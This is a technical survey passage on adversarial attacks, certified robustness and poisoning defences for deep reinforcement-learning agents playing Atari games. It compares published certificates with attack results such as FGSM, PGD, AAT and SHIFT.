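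tampered observation = s + ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

where the loss is a number that grows as the network's preference for that action weakens. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2017, that FGSM could ruin the play of deep reinforcement-learning agents. PGD repeats such a step many times on a smaller scale, so it can find perturbations that a single large step misses.

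Both methods need the network's weights, because the gradient depends on them. An adversary without the weights can train a substitute agent on the same game and compute perturbations against it, but these may have little effect on the target. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests FGSM with and without the target's weights on a Pong DQN that scored 19.8 when not attacked. The score fell to −20.3 with the target's weights, but only to 18.4 with gradients from a substitute.

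Timed attacks tamper with only some frames. One rule from 2017 is to attack when the agent's best action is worth much more than its worst, which in Pong happens as the ball nears the paddle. The adversary needs the agent's action values to pick the moment, and usually the weights to compute the change. Leaving most frames unchanged makes the tampering harder to notice but can reduce the damage. In Breakout, a timed attack left a DQN with 57.7 points, while FGSM on every frame left it with 34.3.

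Reinforcement learning can also train the adversary, by rewarding it for lowering the agent's score. Such an adversary can plan ahead, for instance by steering a submarine away from the surface long before its oxygen runs out, while FGSM and PGD target one decision at a time. Training it requires many games against the agent or a substitute, as well as access to the rewards. Some designs also use the agent's weights. In PA-AD, an attack from 2022, one component chooses how to shift the agent's decision and another computes the pixel changes.

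### A floor and a ceiling

Let W be the lowest average score that any adversary within the budget can force. If a certificate guarantees L and an attack brings the agent down to U, then

L ≤ W ≤ U.

If an agent averages 15 points under attack and has a certificate guaranteeing at least 6, its worst case is between 6 and 15. A better attack might lower the 15 and a tighter proof might raise the 6, but the gap alone doesn't show which bound is further from the true worst case.

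A certified score and an attacked score are comparable only if they are for the same agent, perturbation budget, game length and adversary. A network that plays with noise added to its observations counts as a different agent from the same network without noise. The attacked score is an average over a limited number of games, and statistical certificates hold only with a stated confidence, so a small gap between the two scores may be due to chance.

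If the certified lower bound on one agent's worst-case reward is higher than the upper bound an attack gives for another agent, the first agent has the better worst case, however wide the gap between its own two bounds.

### Where researchers have measured both

In two games, Pong and Freeway, the convex version of SA-DQN had a certificate for every action in its recorded episodes at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Its scores under PGD, 21.0 in Pong and 30.0 in Freeway, were therefore also its guaranteed scores.

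In Road Runner, attacks put a ceiling of 44,732 on the worst-case score of an agent trained with the same method. Certificates gave no useful floor, because more than half of the agent's actions had none. Zhang and colleagues also ran a 50-step PGD attack, which lowered the scores no further. This suggests that the ten-step search had not stopped too early. It is weaker evidence that other kinds of attack would fail, since the longer search follows the same gradients and still doesn't account for what happens later in the game.

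Kumar and colleagues compared a certificate for one agent with an attack on another. In one-point Pong, their smoothed agent's certified lower bound on reward was higher than an undefended agent's reward under attack, so the smoothed agent has the better worst case if the 95 percent confidence bound holds.

The attack suits a budget that covers a whole episode. It looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest value on the true observation. To save budget, it perturbs a frame only if the gap in value between the best action and that one exceeds a preset threshold.

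An undefended agent can be a weak baseline, however. In CartPole, an undefended agent that read five frames at a time was much more vulnerable than one that read a single frame. Kumar and colleagues think the larger input, 20 numbers instead of four, made the network more complex and easier to attack. The input to an Atari network is far larger, at 28,224 numbers.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, using a method adapted from attacks on smoothed image classifiers. The agents did significantly better than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. They proved that no better general formula exists, but the bound can still be loose for a particular agent. They plot the certified and attacked results as curves without listing the values, so the exact size of the gap is unpublished.

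### Why CAMP's agents beat their certificates

*CAMP in the Odyssey* reports the same pattern in more games. For each alternative action, its attack searches for a perturbation that makes the network choose that action. It keeps the successful perturbation whose action has the lowest value, subtracts that perturbation's size from the episode's ℓ2 budget, and leaves the rest for later steps.

The researchers ran this attack with PGD and with AutoPGD, which halves its step size during the search. With smaller steps, the attack often finds a smaller perturbation that still changes the action, so the budget lasts longer and the attack can do more damage. They left out AutoPGD's usual random starting point because it would have used up the budget too quickly. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes. The budgets for the Atari games were 12.75, 38.25, 63.75 and 89.25 grey levels.

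The agents scored higher under attack than their certificates guaranteed, and the paper gives two explanations. One is that a certificate describes the worst case, so agents should score higher in ordinary attacked games. This is true of any lower bound and doesn't show how close the bound is to the actual worst case.

The other is that the attacks start using the budget at the first frame instead of saving it for the frames where a wrong move does the most harm. This could matter a lot. Suppose each forced action takes a perturbation of 12.75 grey levels. Because ℓ2 sizes add up as squares, a budget of 89.25 is enough for (89.25/12.75)² = 49 forced actions. An attack that begins at once will run out of budget after 49 decisions, or about three seconds of play. A round of one-point Pong takes around 100 decisions, and the agent may lose it only by missing the ball at the end.

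Another reason, which the paper doesn't give, is that 10,000 games can certify only a limited guarantee. At a budget of 89.25 with the larger noise level (σ = 25.5), the highest possible guarantee is about 47 percent of a perfect result in one-point Pong and 10 percent in games with many possible scores, such as Freeway. An agent that no attack could harm would therefore still appear to have a gap of at least 90 percent in Freeway. With σ = 12.75, the highest possible guarantee is practically zero in both games.

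The attacked agent may not be the certified one. The published pseudocode for the attack adds no smoothing noise to the frames. If the tests followed this pseudocode, they measured the network without noise, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Comparing the gaps between certificates and attacks across papers is also risky. The noise-trained agents in *CAMP in the Odyssey* gave different results from those of Kumar and colleagues, in certification and under attack, although the two papers used the same training idea. The CAMP researchers suspect differences in the training software and in pixel scaling, as one group fed the network values from 0 to 1 and the other used 0 to 255.

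### One allowance per frame or one per game

Most attacks on Atari agents limit the change to each frame separately, often in the ℓ∞ norm, while policy smoothing and CAMP certify scores against a single ℓ2 budget for the whole episode. Changing every pixel by one grey level throughout a 250-frame game produces a total ℓ2 change 13 times CAMP's largest certified budget. An agent with a high certified score can therefore score poorly under such an attack without contradicting the certificate.

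The adversary's best tactics also depend on the kind of allowance. If it gets a fresh allowance at every frame, it gains nothing by waiting, because it can't carry over what it doesn't use. When one allowance covers the whole game, its main problem is choosing which frames to perturb. It also benefits from searching for the smallest perturbation that works, because halving the size of each perturbation lets it force four times as many actions.

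Threat models can also differ in whether the adversary may alter old frames again. Under policy smoothing, the adversary can alter each frame only once. An adversary that can rewrite the whole four-frame stack at every decision has more freedom, even if each change is equally small.

The results would be easier to compare if researchers recorded the total ℓ2 size of the changes an attack makes during a game. If the attack also follows the certificate's rules about frames, its score is a ceiling for every whole-episode budget at least as large as that total.

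### A learned attack on six games

AAT, an attack by He and colleagues, is designed to coordinate its perturbations over time. It uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to process recent observations, the agent's actions and its own earlier perturbations. Parallel parts of the network cover the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, so that one perturbation can both cause an immediate mistake and advance a longer plan.

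AAT learns from 40,000 recorded games in which simpler attacks or random noise disturbed the agent. For each recorded perturbation, it estimates an advantage A, meaning how much more damage the perturbation did than was typical in that situation. Estimates for unfamiliar situations can be far too high, so AAT replaces A with

A / (1 + λ|A|),

which stays close to A when A is small and can never exceed 1/λ. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer produces a perturbation to match it. This takes 1.6 milliseconds per frame in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM.

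The tests covered DQN agents and agents from three other learning methods. These are the average DQN scores over ten runs:

| Game | No attack | FGSM, weights known | AAT, weights known | FGSM, weights unknown | AAT, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 34.3 | 6.6 | 118.3 | 28.3 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 409 | 2,015 | 569 |
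| Seaquest | 2,385 | 17 | 18 | 290 | 80 |
| Q*bert | 17,891 | 165 | 51 | – | – |
| Space Invaders | 1,005 | 124 | 60 | – | – |

The table omits Q*bert and Space Invaders from the last columns because their published figures appear to contain a copying error. For Q*bert, the averages with unknown weights equal those with known weights to two decimal places for every attack, and for Space Invaders nearly all of them do.

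When the adversary knows the weights, AAT has little advantage over other attacks on an undefended DQN. At least one other attack did slightly better in five of the six games, and FGSM brought most scores close to the minimum in a single step. AAT's advantage is much clearer when the weights are unknown. In Pong, for example, it turned a near-perfect score into a heavy defeat, while FGSM barely lowered the score.

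AAT needs examples of successful attacks to learn from. When He and colleagues trained it only on recordings in which random tampering had lowered the agent's score by less than half, a Seaquest DQN under its attack scored 2,326 points, almost the same as without an attack.

They also attacked agents with defences. One was a Pong DQN trained with the SA-MDP regularization that underlies SA-DQN, which scored 18.9 without an attack:

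| Attack | Year | Score of the SA-trained Pong DQN |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2017 | 17.4 |
| Timed attack | 2017 | 17.3 |
| EDGE, which picks out key moments | 2021 | 13.4 |
| PA-AD, a learned adversary | 2022 | −1.4 |
| AdvRL-GAN, a learned image generator | 2022 | −2.3 |
| AAT | 2026 | −8.2 |

Testing this agent with the attacks available in 2017 would have put the upper bound on its worst-case score at about 17 points. Later attacks lowered that bound by about 25 points. AAT was not always the strongest attack. Against an SA-trained A3C agent, PA-AD lowered the score to −3.4 and AAT only to −1.5.

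These results don't refute any certificate. AAT can perturb the observation at every decision by an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that equals 382 grey levels, enough to change all 28,224 numbers in the observation by more than two levels each. The SA-DQN certificates cover a change of one level. A single AAT perturbation can also be almost four times as large as CAMP's biggest budget for a whole episode.

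The SA-trained agents are the closest that He and colleagues came to testing a certified agent, but their comparison gives only scores, not the number of actions that had certificates. The other defences in their Pong tests were two training methods and two ways of cleaning up the picture, none of which used randomized smoothing.

Running AAT within a certified budget would add no information about the SA-DQN agent whose Pong actions are all certified, because the proof already rules out any damage in those episodes. It would be more useful in Road Runner, where the uncertified actions could allow a large loss that PGD may have missed.

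### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Neither of two new benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning fills this gap. RoAd-RL, a software library by Mohan and colleagues, runs agents under attack and plots their score against the size of the perturbation. Its main measure is the area under that curve divided by the area for the same agent without an attack or a defence, so 1 means no loss. The tests applied three attacks and a range of defences to six agents, which were trained with DQN and two other methods. Including the unattacked and undefended cases, they covered 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes.

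The benchmark has two environments, LunarLander, a landing task with eight input numbers, and a highway-driving task with 25, but no Atari games. It doesn't include certificates either, and Mohan and colleagues list certified robustness as future work. One of the defences adds Gaussian noise, but they measure only its effect on the score.

An agent's score under a single attack may not be its worst case. On LunarLander, the undefended DQN's measure fell to 0.79 under FGSM but only to 0.85 under ten-step PGD, even though PGD searches more thoroughly. Both attacks maximize a loss at each decision, which is not the same as minimizing the final score. The ceiling on the worst-case score should therefore be the lowest score from several attacks.

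Another agent, trained with PPO to drive on a highway, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence. An agent that ignored its observations would produce the same result.

RoAd-RL's plots of score under attack could also show a certified lower bound on the score, provided that both curves used the same norm and the same kind of perturbation budget. The area between the curves would measure how much remains unknown about the agent's worst-case score.

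*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of disturbances. The library tests 17 learning algorithms in 273 configurations, which alter the agent's observations, its actions, the physics of the task, the rewards or the timing of the control loop. On average the robust algorithms outperformed standard ones, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

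The library includes methods that train an agent against a learned observation adversary, and one of them adds a version of the SA penalty, but these methods build on algorithms other than DQN. Chen and colleagues describe their tasks as control and robotics, including humanoid robots, and report their results as measured performance. They do not mention Atari games or certificates when describing the library's aims.

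## What can go wrong outside the certified range?

A certificate covers one kind of change up to a fixed size. A proof for an ℓ∞ budget of one grey level covers every way of changing the pixels of a Pong screen by at most one level each. Tilting the same screen by a degree moves the edges of the paddles and can change some pixels by dozens of levels, so the proof no longer applies, even though the tilt may look almost as harmless.

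### Brighter, blurred or tilted screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on five games with six simple image changes: brightness and contrast, blurring, rotation, a shift of one or two pixels, a slight change of perspective, and compression artifacts. None of them requires access to the agent's weights or a search for the worst pixels.

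In two of the games, Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents trained by SA-DQN and RADIAL. The table gives the share of the score each agent lost, where 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | Bank Heist: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
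| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blurring | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rotation was 1.4 degrees in Bank Heist and 3 degrees in Pong. Robust training gave almost no protection, except that the SA-DQN agent resisted blurring in Bank Heist. But the table doesn't show that robust training did harm, because nearly every agent failed completely.

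Korkmaz claims that robustly trained agents are more fragile than ordinary ones, based on a test that varied the size of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel removed nearly all of the robustly trained agents' score but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agents. The other settings suggest that these numbers are grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, so even the smallest is larger than the one-level change that the certificates cover.

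The lower end of this result is hard to reconcile with the PGD tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Their SA-DQN and RADIAL agents lost almost none of their reward in Pong and Bank Heist at a budget of 3/255, which allows an adversary to brighten every pixel by three levels. PGD may have failed to find that perturbation, or the two sets of agents may have differed.

Korkmaz also disputes that a small norm is a good indication that people won't notice a change. Under LPIPS, which measures visual similarity by comparing how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, 27 of the 30 changes (six in each of five games) were closer to the original than a standard norm-based attack. However, LPIPS can score two pictures as similar even when they differ in a detail that matters in the game. The blur in Pong replaced each pixel with the median of a 3 by 3 square, which erases anything that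 covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. The ball covers about two pixels of an 84 by 84 observation, so the blur may have removed it.

### Can bounds cover such changes?

Oikarinen and colleagues write that RADIAL could easily be extended to rotations and changes in colour or brightness. They point to a technique that Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019).

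The technique places an extra layer in front of the network. The layer takes the settings of the change as its input and produces the altered picture. For a brightness setting b and a contrast setting c, it turns each pixel x into

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1),

which ReLUs can compute. An ordinary verifier can then bound the action values over a range of two numbers instead of 28,224.

Restricting the perturbation to brightness changes can make certification easier because they shift all the pixels together. Suppose one action's lead over another is 3(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5. Raising or lowering both pixels by the same amount, up to 0.1, leaves the lead at 0.3. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 also allows x₁ to fall while x₂ rises, which could reduce the lead to −0.3. The action can therefore be certified against the brightness change but not against the ℓ∞ budget.

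On handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues certified changes roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than they could by converting each change into a pixel norm. Splitting the range of settings into smaller pieces increased the certified size by a further 100 to 300 percent.

Shifts by whole pixels can be checked exactly, without bounds, by running the network on every shifted picture. There are only 25 ways to shift a picture by up to two pixels in each direction. If each of the four stacked frames can shift separately, there are 390,625 combinations. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured for noisy copies, checking them all would take between one and six minutes per decision.

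Nobody appears to have published certificates of this kind for an Atari agent. The closest work is the Pong defence by Everett and colleagues, which evaluates every possible position of a displaced ball. Better verification alone would not make the agents in Korkmaz's tests robust, because their actions actually changed. They would need training that includes the new bounds.

### Frames that show a different situation

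A slightly tilted Pong screen still shows where the ball is, so an ideal agent could play on. An adversary can also draw a realistic frame in which a different move is correct. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack called SHIFT that does this. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who built S-DQN.)

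SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The model is trained on ordinary games to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, each step also nudges the picture towards one that makes the agent choose an action that is bad in the game's true state. Another network keeps the picture looking like the game.

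One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true recent frames. In Freeway, it can draw an extra car that makes the chicken wait. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the frames the agent has already seen, including false ones, so the agent follows a consistent but imaginary game. The agent may see an empty lane when a car is right in front of the chicken.

In Pong, SA-DQN and CAR-DQN agents scored between −20.0 and −21.0 under both versions of SHIFT, even when the attack steered them on only a quarter of the frames. Scores varied more in Freeway, where the standard DQN scored 34.1 without an attack.

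| Freeway agent | SHIFT-O, every frame | SHIFT-O, a quarter | SHIFT-I, every frame | SHIFT-I, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 20.8 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 28.0 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |

(With SHIFT-I, the remaining frames are still generated, but without steering the agent.)

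SA-DQN kept far more of its score than the standard DQN when SHIFT-O attacked every frame. But its 19.4 points were still fewer than the 22.2 scored by the smoothed Freeway agents, which probably moved up regardless of traffic, so SA-DQN may no longer have benefited at all from seeing the road.

DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame, which worked better against simple changes. In Freeway, DP-DQN still scored 27.2 when Sun and colleagues rotated the picture by one degree, and 29.0 under a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255.

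SHIFT needs access to a lot of information, including the agent's policy, its defences and the true screen at every moment. Still, a better network could not fully solve the problem, because a false frame can be identical to a real one that calls for a different move.

### When the game itself changes

Agents can also fail when nobody has tampered with the picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, created by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. For example, the cars in Freeway stand still, and the opponent in Pong stops moving after it returns the ball. A variation of Space Invaders just moves the shields one or three pixels to the right.

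The researchers took agents trained on the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. In a comparison of 15 games with one variation each, IMPALA, a pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance in ten games. The other pixel-based agents generally lost more. People who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes improved in 13 of the 15 games when they switched to the variation. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

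This comparison overstates how often agents fail, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations that they expected people to handle well and that had already lowered most agents' scores. The human players also played the original game first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. But neither the choice of variations nor the practice explains why an agent that can cross a busy road struggles when the cars are parked.

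A likely explanation comes from Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down and so reveals the ball's height. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that agents rely on this cue, which stops working when the opponent freezes.

A pixel-norm certificate can't reveal this weakness, because the agent receives the altered game's true screen, so the perturbation is zero. A verifier could even certify the agent's action at every new screen, including the moves that lose the point.

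None of the tested agents was trained for certified robustness, so the study doesn't show whether such training would help. SA-DQN's penalty gives an agent little incentive to stop relying on the opponent's paddle, because changing pixel values by one level doesn't move the paddle.

### Poisoned training data

An adversary may also alter the data an agent learns from, which is called poisoning. A certificate for the trained network remains mathematically valid, but it may certify a bad action that the adversary planted. The risk is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns entirely from recorded games, often collected by someone else.

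*COPA* (2022) claims to be the first work to certify general offline reinforcement learning against poisoning. It divides the recorded games into groups, trains one agent on each group and lets the agents vote on every move. An altered game affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 40 agents favour one action and 10 favour another, an adversary would have to alter at least 15 games to produce a tie. With 50 agents, even a unanimous vote can't be certified against more than 24 altered games.

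*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate groups with differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing individual records. It limits each record's influence on training and adds random noise to the updates, so changing a few records barely changes the probability of any outcome. This also limits what an adversary can achieve by changing them.

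If an outcome has probability p after training on clean data, its probability after training on poisoned data is at least

e^(−ε)(p − δ).

Here ε and δ describe the privacy guarantee and are not a pixel budget and a perturbation. For a fixed δ, ε grows with the number of altered records and shrinks as the training noise increases. The same reasoning gives a floor for the average score:

average score after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε)(average score on clean data − bδ),

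where scores lie between 0 and b. As an invented example, an agent that averages 16 points in a game with a maximum of 34 is guaranteed 9.7 points at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. At ε = 1 the guarantee falls to 5.9. The researchers obtained better floors from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that keeps tighter account of how ε accumulates over many training steps.

A single action can be certified by training 50 agents with different random noise and letting them vote. Ignoring δ, poisoning can shrink the leading action's expected share of the vote by a factor of at most e^ε and raise the runner-up's by at most the same factor. If the shares are 80 and 15 percent and ε = 0.5, the leader keeps at least 48 percent and the runner-up gets at most 25 percent, so the action is certified. At ε = 1, the leader could fall to 29 percent and the runner-up could rise to 41 percent, so the action can't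 be certified.

The method covers two kinds of poisoning. The adversary can interfere while the games are being recorded, in which case the budget counts whole games, or edit the finished dataset, in which case it counts single moves. The tests used two million moves per game, from 976 recorded games of Freeway and 3,648 of Breakout. These are the results for DQN agents, with the budgets averaged over all decisions:

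| Game | Training | Average score | Altered moves tolerated | Altered games tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

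At similar scores, the new method tolerated almost six times as many altered games as COPA in Freeway, but only 15 percent more in Breakout. The Freeway agents may also be easy to certify because they play poorly. They scored about 16, lower than the smoothed agents that probably always moved up, although the game settings may differ.

The score floors are the bigger advance. COPA uses a branching search like CROP's, so it requires a game without randomness and can't cover a full game. The highest scores it could guarantee were 5 over 400 steps of Freeway and 2 over 75 steps of Breakout. Liu and colleagues certified full games and allowed randomness. They guaranteed at least half the score with 7.17 percent of the Freeway training games poisoned (about 70) and 2.05 percent of the Breakout training games poisoned (about 75).

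They compare the Freeway figure with 0.008 percent for COPA. That percentage can't refer to the same dataset, because 0.008 percent of 976 games is less than one game, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, although the improvement is real.

The score floor also applies to the average over all agents that the noisy training might produce, so an individual agent can score below it. The researchers estimated that average from ten games with each of the 50 agents, using a formula that assumes 500 independent results. But games played by the same agent are not independent samples of the training process. At 99.9 percent confidence, the formula's margin of error is 9 percent of the score range for 500 results and 28 percent for 50, so the published floors may be somewhat too high.

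### Tampered actions

Certificates for observations assume that the game carries out the action the agent chose. An adversary that intercepts the controls can replace "up" with "down" without changing any pixels. In Pong, a few such changes as the ball arrives could make the agent lose a point.

Mu and colleagues extend their divergence-based score bound to tampered actions. As with noisy observations, the bound relies on randomness to limit how much tampering can change the probability of each outcome.

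Suppose a game has three actions, and the agent plays its intended action half the time and picks one of the three at random otherwise. The intended action has a probability of 2/3 and each of the others has 1/6, so an adversary that swaps the intended action before the random draw can multiply the probability of any action by at most four. If the agent normally loses 1 percent of its games, one swap can raise this to at most 4 percent, two swaps to 16 percent and three to 64 percent.

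The agent has to win 99 percent of its games even though a third of its moves are unintended. The bound no longer holds if an adversary overrides the action after the random draw, because the adversary can then make an unlikely move certain.
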